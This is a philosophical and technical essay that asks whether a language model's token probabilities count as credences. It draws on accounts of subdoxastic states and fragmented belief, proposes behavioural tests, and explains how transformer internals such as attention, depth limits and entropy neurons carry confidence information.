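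Confidence reports also depart from what a Bayesian calculation would give. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, found that people take sensory uncertainty into account when reporting confidence, but that simple heuristic models describe their reports better than Bayesian models do. Rahnev's 2026 review, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, collects many cases in which confidence changes but accuracy does not. In one, Koizumi and colleagues laid a left-tilted grating over a right-tilted one and asked which had the higher contrast. Participants were more confident when both gratings had high contrast than when both had low contrast, though they were right equally often. One common explanation is that confidence depends too much on evidence for the chosen answer and too little on evidence against it.

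Not every experiment fits this pattern. Rahnev also describes one by Spence and colleagues in which stronger signals lowered people's confidence while their accuracy stayed the same. But such mistakes do not show that confidence is independent of sensory uncertainty, because people can use the right information and still combine it badly.

### How much of the distribution gets out

The width of a distribution is only one of its properties. Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015), in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability*, distinguish between a full distribution in the brain and a single number that summarises it. They suggest that the more flexibly the brain can send this summary to other systems, the less accurately it can read the summary out. A person could then use an overall level of confidence in many ways while the details of the distribution stay within the visual system.

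Yeon and Rahnev (2020) found evidence for an even more drastic simplification. They briefly showed people an array of circles in four colours and asked which colour was the most common. Sometimes all four colours were available as answers and sometimes only two. Suppose white is the most common, but someone sees green as the most common, and the options are white and blue. If they still have information about all four colours, they can pick whichever of white and blue seemed more common. If they have kept only "green", they have to guess. Yeon and Rahnev's data best fitted a model in which people keep only the colour that seemed most common.

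The most common colour had always been among the options, so Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, suspected that people kept so little information about the other colours because they had little reason to pay attention to them. Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 30 students each, adding questions that left out the most common colour and changing the numbers of circles.

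| Experiment | Circles of each colour | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 11, 11, 11 | One colour, by an inconclusive margin |
| 2 | 20, 17, 9, 3 | The two most common colours |
| 3 | 23, 19, 6, 1 | All four colours |

In the third experiment, half the questions asked people to compare the two rarest colours, so remembering only the two most common no longer worked well. The model with all four colours came out nearly a million times more likely than the model with two.

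This is strong evidence that people can retain more than Yeon and Rahnev's results suggested, but weaker evidence that they retain a probability distribution. Someone could tell there were more green circles than red ones by remembering roughly how many there were of each, without assigning any probability to green being the most common colour. Lee and colleagues say that the values in their models need not be probabilities in the strict sense.

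A test with motion comes closer to showing a full distribution. A moving object leaves a streak on the retina, and the streak has the same orientation whether the object moves left or right. If the visual system uses streaks to help estimate direction, it should sometimes assign some probability to the opposite direction. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution in the human visual cortex* reports decoded distributions with two peaks, a shape that a mean and a width could not capture. These distributions predicted the direction and size of people's errors.

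Even so, the supporters in Rahnev and colleagues' joint paper accept that the evidence up to 2021 was compatible with rich probabilities that stay inside a perceptual module, with only a summary available for flexible decisions, though they find wider access more plausible. The two-peaked distributions do not decide between these possibilities, because they predict errors about motion itself, which could arise within vision.

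### Whether perception has credences

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to degrees of belief inside perception. Michael Rescorla thinks Bayesian models explain so much about what people see that there is good reason to believe perceptual systems really assign probabilities to hypotheses. In *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, Block (2018) observes that neurons responding most to vertical motion also respond to horizontal motion, but that vertical motion in plain view does not look at all horizontal. He argues that the best Bayesian approach does not require perception to represent probabilities.

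How things look is good evidence about conscious perception but weaker evidence about unconscious states. For example, nobody expects to be aware of the weights their visual system gives to disparity and texture.

Morrison goes further than Rescorla in arguing that conscious experiences themselves assign degrees of confidence. As someone who might be your friend Isaac walks towards you from far away, your experience could assign increasing confidence to its being Isaac. Denison (2017), in *Precision, not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, objects that this requires perception to sort what it detects into categories, and that the categorisation would have to be fast and automatic. Morrison replies in *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization* that most of their disagreement is terminological, but accepts that they really differ over whether perception categorises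 automatically. If Morrison is right, some graded information in perception is conscious, and so lacks one of the marks of a subdoxastic state.

### Grammar and word prediction

People's judgments about sentences are graded too. "What did Anna buy?" is fine, "What do you wonder whether Anna bought?" sounds odd, and "Who do you wonder whether bought the car?" sounds worse. When linguists ask people to rate sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, many sentences get intermediate ratings.

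All-or-nothing grammatical rules could produce graded judgments in combination with memory limits and other factors, so graded judgments do not show that the stored grammar is itself graded. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" obeys the rules of English (the dog chased the cat, which bit the mouse, which died), but most people reject it because it is hard to follow. A sentence can also get a low rating because it describes something bizarre. Speakers can report how bad a sentence sounds, but they generally cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

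Word predictability is a clearer case of graded information. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the word's probability given the preceding text. Each halving of $p$ adds one bit of surprisal. Reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal, so a drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 slows readers about as much as a drop from 1/512 to 1/1024. Readers could easily say that "dog" is more likely than "treaty" after "She went out to walk the", but they would struggle to rank two very unlikely words that differ in reading time. The slowing suggests that their language processing is sensitive to differences they could not put into numbers. It does not prove that readers compute probabilities, since an unexpected word may also be harder to fit into the meaning of the sentence.

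This sensitivity is not encapsulated in the way the Ponzo illusion is, because a reader's beliefs can affect how predictable a word is. After "The capital of Australia is", a reader who knows the answer will expect "Canberra", and one who doesn't may expect "Sydney". The resulting probability may still have few uses beyond reading.

### Use without full integration

Uncertainty about the orientation of a grating can affect how people classify it and how confident they say they are, even though nobody could state that uncertainty in degrees. This is a fairly wide range of uses, but they all concern the grating the person is looking at, and people typically make such judgments over hundreds of similar trials. None of the experiments tests for the kind of inference in Stich's example about Chomsky.

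In a visual version of that example, you become convinced that the laboratory lamp is faulty if the standard deviation of your visual system's estimate is above 5 degrees. Even if the standard deviation were 6 degrees, you would not conclude from this that the lamp is faulty. But you might notice that you felt unsure and infer from that feeling that something was wrong with the light. Your belief that you are unsure can combine with any other belief, even though it captures little of the information that produced it. So the exact standard deviation could remain isolated while a rough summary of it was available for any reasoning.

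A language model could similarly write "I'm not sure" and then reason from those words without being able to use the token probabilities themselves. Encapsulation is not the main concern, because anything in the preceding text can in principle affect a token probability.

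## How much integration a belief needs, and what that asks of token probabilities

Stich did not say how wide a range of uses a state needs to count as a belief. A demanding standard would make it easy to show that token probabilities do not qualify, but it might also exclude much of what people believe.

### Evans on projects

Gareth Evans approached the question through the philosophy of language. If speakers understand new sentences by using a theory of meaning, a set of axioms about words, they do so even though hardly any of them could state those axioms. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, refers to Evans in describing an alternative, on which speakers merely have dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, in patterns that match the axioms.

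Evans used an example about poison to distinguish such a disposition from a belief. A rat that fell ill after eating a certain food will avoid it. A person who believes the food is poisonous can also avoid it, feed it to an enemy, or take tiny doses to build up resistance. What the person does depends on their other beliefs and desires, whereas the rat's state leads only to avoidance. Evans thought that the information behind our grasp of language is limited in a similar way. He wrote that it is "not even potentially at the service of any other project" (quoted in Thompson, 2016, *Believe It or Not*).

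Stich's account is mainly about inferences from belief to belief, and Evans adds desires and actions. This addition makes the idea easier to apply to language models, because researchers can give a model different tasks and see whether the same information affects its choices in all of them. It also shows that counting effects is a poor way to measure integration. Token probabilities affect every word a model writes, but if they only ever help to pick the next word, they still serve only one project.

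### Davies on concepts

Martin Davies thought that both of Stich's marks rest on a more basic feature of beliefs, that their contents are conceptualised. *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (Skidelsky, 2007) sets out his proposal. Davies borrows Evans's generality constraint, under which someone who can think that the soup is hot and that the bath is deep must also be able to think that the bath is hot, since they already have the concepts this thought requires. States of early vision need not meet this condition. A visual state can represent a displacement of five seconds of arc in someone who has never heard of seconds of arc, and the system it belongs to may be unable to represent the displacement of anything else the person can think about.

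A linguist may have every concept that appears in a rule of grammar and still be unable to reason from the rule her language system stores. Davies can accept this, because his test is whether being in the state requires the person to use those concepts. It does not, since the linguist's language system would store the rule even if she had never studied syntax.

He also gives a reason to doubt that a conscious sign of a state is enough to make it a belief. If a state in your language system caused an itch whenever it was active, you could learn to report the itch reliably, but that would not make you believe a principle of syntax.

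Skidelsky objects that a lack of conceptual content cannot be what makes a state subdoxastic. Davies himself holds that perceptual experiences have non-conceptual content, yet experiences are conscious and nobody would group them with the hidden steps of early vision. The objection works against the proposal as a way of sorting all mental states, but it is weaker against the claim that beliefs must be conceptualised, because experiences are not beliefs.

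Token probabilities meet the generality constraint too easily to be good evidence of concepts. Softmax gives every token some probability after any text, even nonsense. So a model that assigns a probability to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", and one to "Tokyo" after "The capital of Japan is", also assigns one to "Tokyo" after "The capital of Australia is". The output format guarantees this recombination whether or not the model has anything like the concept of a capital. Better evidence would be that the model can use what it has learned about capitals in different kinds of tasks, which is close to what Evans required.

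### Smithies on conscious judgment

In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Declan Smithies (2012) rejects integration as the mark of belief. He asks why it is irrational to believe both a claim and its denial, but not irrational for a linguist to deny a rule that her own language system stores. He tests two answers with variations on Stich's example about Chomsky. In both variations, you believe that if rule r is true, Chomsky is mistaken.

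| | Would you judge r true if you considered it? | Would you infer that Chomsky is mistaken? | Smithies's verdict on your state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible but isolated | Yes | No | A belief |
| Integrated but inaccessible | No | Yes | Not a belief |

Smithies thinks you are irrational in both cases. If you are ready to judge that r is true and you accept the conditional, you are committed to the conclusion about Chomsky, and only a belief could commit you to it. If you are not ready to judge that r is true, you are not justified in drawing the conclusion, even though some state in you leads you to draw it. He concludes that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it consciously. He extends this to degrees of belief, which he takes to be dispositions to have conscious feelings of confidence.

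If Smithies is right, no experiment on how a model uses its token probabilities could show that they are credences. We would have to find out whether the model is conscious and whether the probabilities give rise to feelings of confidence.

Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, replies that the cases leave out too much. The first omits the reason you don't draw the conclusion, and something may be interfering with a state that would otherwise combine with your other beliefs. Smithies mentions people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse but often fail to draw the obvious consequences. Malmgren points out that this condition very plausibly results from impairments, so the belief may be the kind of state that combines with other beliefs, even if the impairments prevent it from doing so.

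Alternatively, nothing is interfering, and your mind is built so that this state cannot combine with your beliefs. Malmgren then doubts that you are irrational, because it is implausible that rationality requires inferences we could not make without substantially reconfiguring our minds. This seems a good reply, because the failure looks most irrational when we imagine that you could have drawn the conclusion, and in that case your state is not isolated.

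The second case is harder to assess because it is difficult to imagine in detail. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker that comes close. Ron plays expert chess but gives his classmates sincere and terrible advice about their games. He would not endorse the principles behind his own moves, but the natural explanation of his play is that he has many sound beliefs about chess strategy. Suppose Ron also bet money on those principles, chose his opponents by them and used them to predict who would win. It would seem arbitrary to deny that he believed them merely because he never consciously judged them to be true.

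Smithies could answer that he wants to identify the states we can assess as rational or irrational, not to describe how people ordinarily use the word "belief". He accepts that other concepts of belief may serve other purposes. In his post on subdoxastic states, he calls the unconscious counterparts of beliefs "z-liefs". A reader who agrees with him can read the rest of the discussion as asking whether models have z-liefs that come in degrees. How widely a model can use the information in a token probability is a factual question whether we call the states beliefs or z-liefs.

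### How divided human beliefs are

The strictest version of Stich's idea is that a state is a belief only if it can combine with every other belief the person has. Marley-Payne calls this strong integration in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* and argues that even ordinary beliefs fail to meet it.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1982 that he had once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north to south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments that never appeared together, so that the whole "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

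Egan describes how someone like this might behave. On the train, he points along the track when asked which way is north. On Nassau Street, he points across the street. He doesn't act in either place like someone who thinks Princeton is geometrically impossible, and it is unclear what acting that way would involve. Egan concludes that attributing one inconsistent set of beliefs to Lewis would not explain his behaviour, and that we should instead credit him with two maps, each consistent, and say when he uses which. Both maps show the street and the track as parallel, so his belief that they are parallel guides him whichever map he is using.

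Other examples involve a single piece of information. A friend of Egan's was watching a film at home when a storm cut off the electricity. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. If asked whether the computer needed electricity, the friend would have impatiently said yes.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people who can spell "dreamt" have the information needed to answer, but cannot immediately use it for this purpose. Elga and Rayo compare this to having a telephone book and a number. The book contains the name that goes with the number, but you may have to read every entry to find it.

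They describe such people with what they call an access table, which lists the information available to someone in each kind of situation. Their example is Jack, who has a neighbour named Beatrice Ogden. Jack can say which flat she lives in if he hears her name, but he cannot produce her name if he hears the number of the flat. Elga and Rayo would prefer to give a set of credences for each situation instead of all-or-nothing information. With numbers invented for illustration, part of Jack's table might look like this:

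| Situation | Jack's credence that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him her name and asks for the flat | 0.95 |
| Someone gives him the flat and asks for a name | 0.05 |

No single credence would predict both responses. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo build a decision theory from families of credences like these. Their theory requires ordinary people to reason often in ways that bring their credences together, but not to see every logical consequence of their beliefs.

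Most of these examples are anecdotal or invented, so they provide little evidence of how common such divisions are. But the spelling puzzle works on many readers, and one clear case is enough to refute a standard that every belief is supposed to meet.

A defender of the strict standard could reply that Stich was talking about inferences a person *could* make. Once someone mentions "dreamt", you can draw any conclusion from its spelling. Marley-Payne considers a version of this reply, on which only barriers built into the mind count against a state being a belief. He answers that if the mind consists entirely of modules, as Peter Carruthers argues, even the beliefs we express in words would face such barriers, so on this version nobody would have any beliefs. His answer depends on a disputed theory of the mind. A simpler problem is that the strict standard becomes very hard to test once it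 excuses any failure that a hint might have prevented.

### Words, actions and the weaker standard

Marley-Payne argues mainly against the view that only attitudes we can put into words are integrated enough to be beliefs. In one of his examples, Maya finds her way around Brussels using a mental picture of its streets. She cannot describe most of what the picture contains, and when she learns in a lecture what share of the city is parkland, she cannot add this to the picture. So what she can say and what she can visualise are partly cut off from each other.

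He suggests a weaker standard, that a belief must be able to combine with a sufficient number of others, and argues that many states we do not express in words meet it too. For example, Ben has heard that his usual bridge is closed and will tell anyone who asks, but he still sets off towards it in the morning. The state that guides his driving is more than a reflex, because it combines with his other beliefs and desires. He takes his dry cleaning along because the old route passes the cleaner's, and if he wants a bagel he changes the route to go past the deli.

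In another of his examples, a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer hit several backhands down one side until Rafael Nadal stopped moving, then attacked the other side. The shots depended on Nadal's speed, Federer's abilities and the flight of the ball, and they came too fast for conscious deliberation.

Ben's case is more convincing than Federer's. The tennis example shows that many kinds of information can affect a state, but that state might still serve only to win the point. Ben's state helps him get to work, drop off his laundry and find breakfast. The difference matters for token probabilities. Anything in the preceding text can affect them, but this does not show that they can affect anything beyond the next word.

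### What a graded standard can exclude

If a belief needs only some integration, almost any state could qualify. One could say that the disparity state in Stich's example is a belief that the person can access only for seeing depth. Egan recognises this danger. He says that some pattern of behaviour should make it wrong to interpret a subject as acting on beliefs, and that a theory that fits any behaviour by adding more fragments does not explain anything.

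Elga and Rayo propose that the situations in an access table should be specific enough to account for most of what the person does, but general enough that the table describes it systematically. Jack's table meets this condition if it also covers his other neighbours and predicts how he will answer questions nobody has asked him yet.

Fluctuating token probabilities fit the compromise less well. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the probability of the same answers depended heavily on the preceding text. If we assign the models a separate credence after each prompt, and so give every new wording its own row, the table merely lists their outputs. To explain anything, it would need a general rule about which wordings go together, and the rule would have to predict results with new prompts.

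Norby goes further in *Against fragmentation* and argues that, in the contexts where philosophers usually mention them, fragments do not correspond to anything psychological. Elga and Rayo partly anticipate this criticism by saying that the rows of an access table need not match separate components of the mind. Their tables describe what information someone can use and when, without specifying the mechanism. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that calling an isolated state a fragment of belief does not explain its isolation or make it less isolated.

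Skidelsky summarises a related difficulty raised by the philosopher Mark Richard. Suppose a visual state leads to the belief that one patch of dots looks nearer than another. That belief can lead to almost any other belief. If we count the two steps as a single pattern of inference, the visual state can also lead to almost any belief, so it is as promiscuous as the belief it produced.

The same trick would work for token probabilities. A probability of 0.7 helps to select the word "Canberra", and a model can reason from that word to conclusions about embassies, flights or the weather. If only the word carried information forward, the reasoning would be the same had the probability been 0.99. To avoid Richard's result, we should count a later effect as a use of the probability only if changing the probability, while keeping the word the same, would have changed the effect.

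Hints are another way to tell isolated states from neglected beliefs. A person who cannot think of a word ending in "mt" needs only a reminder. But a reminder does not let an ordinary speaker reason from a stored rule of grammar. The speaker has to learn the rule again, from a linguist or a textbook, and then reasons from the new belief. If a model ignores its confidence when it makes a choice, but takes it into account when prompted to consider how sure it is, the failure looks more like neglect than isolation, provided the prompt does not supply the missing information.

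A graded standard therefore still rules out many states. A state is not a credence if it affects only one kind of task, if its strength makes no difference beyond the output it selects, or if the person or model cannot use it elsewhere even with a suitable reminder. The standard leaves some cases borderline, such as a state that affects three or four closely related tasks, but it does not require more of a language model than people manage.

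### The argument about token probabilities

With this standard, the case against treating token probabilities as credences is short:

1. Credences are inferentially integrated: their strength can make a difference across many kinds of reasoning and action.
2. Token probabilities are not inferentially integrated.
3. So token probabilities are not credences, however well calibrated they are.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and calibration does not help to avoid it, since even an isolated number can match the facts.

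Smithies would reject the claim that credences must be integrated, though he would hardly be more willing to call token probabilities credences. Other philosophers could accept the claim and ask for evidence that token probabilities are isolated. That evidence has to come from experiments and from the structure of the network. Philosophers writing about models have mostly discussed what to look for.

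Hofweber and colleagues' formula turns the probabilities of assenting and dissenting replies into a credence. This need not challenge the argument, because token probabilities could be a way to measure a model's credences without being the credences themselves, just as the height of the liquid in a thermometer is a way to measure temperature but is not itself a temperature. For the measurement to work, the model would need some integrated state that the probabilities track, and the formula does not show that there is one.

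Keeling and Street think it is plausible that language models have credences, though they find the current evidence inconclusive. They are more doubtful about how researchers measure them. Even if models have credences, they say, the published measurements might generally be wrong, because token probabilities, repeated samples and stated confidence may all fail to track those credences. Someone who holds this view can accept the whole argument above, which would explain why token probabilities are an unreliable measure.

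Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four conditions that a representation inside a model should meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent (a claim and its denial are not both represented as true), uniform across subjects, and used by the model. The use condition is the closest to integration, but it is weaker, since a model could use a representation for only one purpose. Adding uniformity excludes more cases, but a representation could still work the same way across geography, medicine and law while affecting only the choice of the next word.

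A 2026 position paper argues against treating token probabilities as the probabilities of events in the world. Suppose a model has learned that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. If you ask for its best prediction of the next toss, it should put nearly all its probability on "heads", but if you ask it to imitate a toss, it should put 0.7 on "heads". The model has the same information about the coin in both cases, and each token probability is right for its task. This is a reason to deny that the token probability is a credence about the coin, and it would apply even if the network used that probability in many ways.

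On a view like Friedman and Duede's, whether a model has a degree of belief depends more on how it responds across situations than on the mechanism behind the responses. Marley-Payne also favours an account of belief based on action, and Elga and Rayo want to be able to say that two creatures with completely different brains have the same information. Any test has to start with behaviour, since a state that never affected what a model did would be a poor candidate for a credence. But behaviour alone may not be enough to identify which state is responsible for it. A model could hedge, abstain and bet just as a well-informed person would, using some internal estimate of its own accuracy, while the token probability of its answer played no part.

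### This number and the model

The argument is only about token probabilities, so its conclusion is compatible with the model having credences of some other kind. By analogy, suppose that a quiz contestant, when asked for the capital of Australia, would say "Canberra" 70 percent of the time and would otherwise say "Sydney" or fall silent. An observer could estimate that percentage by asking her many times, but she does not reason from it and may not know it. She still has a credence about the capital of Australia, which might well be different from 0.7.

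Language models may also have an internal confidence representation, a pattern in their activations that tracks whether an answer is right. If this pattern guided what the model reports, when it abstains and how it reasons, it could be a credence even if the token probability were isolated. The model could then have degrees of belief, but that would not support treating the token probability as a credence unless experiments showed that it and the internal representation were the same thing or that one controlled the other.

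To show that a model has no credences at all, one would need to search for any state that plays the role of a credence and find none. Ruling out the token probability is a small part of that search. The search must also allow for intermediate results, because a model might use a state widely when answering factual questions and nowhere else.

### Five tests

Evans's poison example suggests taking one graded state and seeing how many different kinds of project it can serve. Five types of evidence seem most useful. For each, suppose a model has 0.7 confidence that the capital of Australia is Canberra and 0.3 that it is Sydney.

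Report is the simplest. When asked how sure it is, the model should say about 70 percent, and the figure should change when the underlying state changes. A reliable figure is not enough, as Davies's itch shows. Training could attach a phrase to an internal state without giving the model any other use for the information. It could also teach the model to estimate, from the question alone, how often systems like it make mistakes. The report would then be accurate without depending on the state.

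Control of action concerns what the model does when nobody asks about its confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and the model's answer has a 0.7 probability of being right. If a wrong answer loses one point, the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the model should answer. If a wrong answer loses four points, the expected score is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so it should decline. A model might decline just because a question looks difficult, so the evidence that the internal state controls the choice is stronger if researchers alter that state directly and the choice changes as expected.

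A belief should also be available for several decisions at once. If the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital is 0.7, it should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Canberra is the capital. If acting on the wrong city would cost it ten dollars, it should also pay up to three dollars to look up the answer, since there is a 0.3 chance that this would save the ten. A model that offered 70 cents for the ticket but only 50 cents to look up the answer would be acting on a confidence of 0.7 in one decision and 0.95 in the other. Arbitrary decisions are more informative than ones that resemble the training data. The nearest thing to Stich's example would be an instruction to reply in French if its confidence in Canberra is above 0.6 and in German otherwise, without first writing the confidence down. Only the instruction connects French with Australian geography, so the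 model would have to combine the instruction with the state itself.

Credences also respond to evidence, and Malmgren finds it very implausible that someone could believe something without even the slightest tendency to reconsider it in the light of evidence. Suppose that the model learns that a friend who names the right city 80 percent of the time, and the other city the rest of the time, has said "Sydney". Its confidence in Canberra should fall to

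$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37$$

Requiring this exact figure would be unfair, because people rarely update so precisely. But the shift should be in the right direction, be larger for a more reliable friend, and show up in the model's decisions as well as its next answer. The token probability of "Sydney" could also rise merely because the word has just appeared in the text. Researchers can check for this by having the friend mention Sydney without saying that it is the capital.

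Reasoning in several steps tests the state most, because the model's doubt about one conclusion has to affect the next. Suppose the model is 70 percent sure that the capital is Canberra and 90 percent sure that a certain embassy is in the capital, and has no other reason to place the embassy in Canberra. If the two uncertainties are independent, it should be about 63 percent sure that the embassy is in Canberra, since 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. But once the model has written "The capital is Canberra", the text doesn't show that it was only 70 percent sure. A model that continued as if that sentence were certain would be 90 percent sure that the embassy is in Canberra, with no allowance for its original doubt.

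## Where a token probability goes inside a transformer

The text does not record the 0.7 behind "Canberra", so the number can affect a later report or decision only through the network itself. In a transformer, the type of network behind the models discussed here, the most obvious route is closed, but another is partly open.

### One prediction, step by step

When a transformer processes the input "The capital of Australia is", every layer adds something to the vector at each position. This running total is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The vector for "is" encodes little more than the word itself at the first layer, but by the last layer it contains what the network needs to predict the next word.

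Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions. Each position supplies a key, which helps determine how much other positions draw on it, and a value, which is the information they receive. At "is", attention might bring in the information that the sentence is about the capital of Australia. A small network, the multilayer perceptron, then processes each position separately and might add something that favours "Canberra". A position cannot draw on later ones, so in Levinstein and Herrmann's example, "Mike Trout plays for the", the vector for "plays" can draw on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for".

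After the last layer, the network rescales the vector at "is" to a standard size and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get the logits. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program uses them to draw a token. If it draws "Canberra", the network converts that word into a starting vector, which would be the same if the word's probability had been 0.99 or if a user had typed it.

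The program that draws the token receives the distribution and passes only the token back to the model. No layer takes a probability such as 0.7 as input, unless developers change the design to feed whole distributions back in. The probability that softmax produces has no use beyond its effect on the choice of token.

This argument does not settle whether models have credences, because a token probability is only the final output of a long computation. The network keeps most of the activations that led to it, and those activations might do what a credence does.

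### The activations behind the number

When the network processes the next token, it can attend to the keys and values from every earlier position, including the position of "is", where it computed the distribution.

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 on an obscure question about opera and 0.95 on an easy question about Canberra. The rest of the probability goes to "No" in both cases.

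| | Opera question | Canberra question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Logit of "Yes" minus logit of "No" | 0.20 | 2.94 |
| Token that returns as input | Yes | Yes |

By softmax, the gaps between the logits are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The network computes each gap from the final vector, so the two final vectors must differ along the direction that separates "Yes" from "No". If some of this difference is already present before the last layer, later positions can receive it through attention. If someone then asks the model "How sure are you?", that difference could lead it to give a lower figure for the opera question, even though it wrote the same word both times.

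The model could also give a lower figure just because the opera question looks harder. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the activations without changing the text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this with the open model Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They steered the state from which the network computes the first token of its answer, and the confidence it then stated did not change. Steering a state that forms just after the answer did change it. A negative result with one kind of steering vector cannot show that no information travels from the earlier position, but it does show that a model need not use a route just because it is available.

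### The depth limit

Attention in layer 10 works with what layer 9 produced, both at the current position and at earlier ones. In general, a layer's output at one position can reach later positions only through the layers above it. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) point out that this wastes information, because when a model generates a new token, its lower layers cannot use the higher-layer outputs it has already computed at earlier positions.

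If information about how likely an answer is to be right forms in layer 20 of a 32-layer model, layers 21 to 32 at later positions can use it. If it forms in layer 31, only layer 32 can use it, which leaves almost no further computation before the next word. What layer 32 adds never reaches a later position, because there is no layer 33. The exact gap of 0.20 or 2.94 depends on that last addition, so later positions can receive at best an earlier version of the gap.

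Some evidence suggests that the prediction takes its final form in the late layers. Anthropic's researchers estimated, for each layer, which words the activations make a model more likely to say, immediately or later. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were often topics or intermediate results. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the estimated words included "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, they switched to the next word of the sentence.

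Each further step of computation on a piece of information also moves it up a layer. Fan and colleagues tested how this affects performance by training small models to track something that changes repeatedly. In one task, the model had to work out where an agent ended up after moving and turning in a small grid. An ordinary transformer was right 68 percent of the time, while a modified one that could attend to its own higher layers was right every time. In another task, the model had to follow short programs that kept changing three variables. The ordinary transformer scored 33.7 percent with four layers and 47.4 percent with eight, while the modified one scored 99.1 percent.

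These tasks require many updates in a fixed order. Comparing a confidence level with a threshold takes far fewer steps, so the depth limit should not prevent a large model from doing it. The limit matters more if the model has to combine its confidence levels for several conclusions one after another.

Writing something down removes the limit, because the written text enters the model again at the first layer. If a model writes "I am about 55 percent sure", every layer at later positions can use that sentence. But the model is then reasoning from a statement about its confidence, and the statement may be wrong.

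### Temperature and re-reading

The program applies the temperature after the network has computed the logits, so changing it does not affect any activation. At temperature 2, the logit gap in the Canberra question shrinks from 2.94 to 1.47, and the chance of drawing "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.81.

A model that isn't given the temperature can infer it only from the sampled text. The chance of drawing "No" rises from 0.05 at temperature 1 to 0.19 at temperature 2. A later position could in principle compare the drawn word with the activations that produced the prediction. After many unlikely words, the model might infer that the temperature was high, much as someone might infer from the typos in their own letter that they were tired when they wrote it.

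The activations depend only on the text and the network's fixed weights, so a model that processes a conversation it wrote earlier computes the same keys and values again, apart from rounding. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this when they put a model's answer into the prompt instead of having the model generate it again. Programs store keys and values to save time, but the network can recompute them from the text, so a model has no private record of how confident it was.

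This does not isolate the information. Someone who arrived at the same level of confidence every time they read a question could still use that confidence for many purposes. But the text before the answer has to stay the same, because the answer's probability depends heavily on that text, as Kim and Kang found. If a developer copies an answer into a new conversation, the network computes new activations, which may not include the ones that produced the original probability.

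### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some parts of a network seem to adjust how much probability it gives its most likely token, with little effect on which token that is. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied the best-known kind, entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the neurons are single units of the multilayer perceptron in the last layer. They have large output weights, so they add a lot to the residual stream, but in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero.

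These neurons affect the output through the rescaling that comes before the unembedding. Suppose the part of the final vector that matters for the logits has length 3, and a neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it, so the whole vector has length 5. Rescaling the vector to length 3 multiplies all of it by 3/5, including the part that matters. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne become 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.67 to 0.54, but the cities stay in the same order. This has the same effect as raising the temperature, except that it happens inside the network and can differ for each word.

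To check this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, at their average activity, once with the rescaling free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the rescaling constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect of fixing them, and in some cases nearly all. They found similar neurons in other model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

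One of the six seems to work as a hedge. It makes predictions slightly worse when the model's most probable word is right, but prevents large errors when the model gives a wrong word high probability. It is especially active in repeated text, where the next word is usually easy to predict. Keeping its activity from rising during the repetition lowered the entropy of the output by up to 70 percent.

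Later work mostly supports this account. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), disabling three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the prediction error by only 0.1 percent. In versions of the model without the rescaling, disabling them had almost no effect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a pair of directions in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B that closely track the output's entropy and appear to influence it in the same way.

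However, these neurons do not explain why training a model as an assistant tends to make it overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar properties. Another limitation is that the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards.

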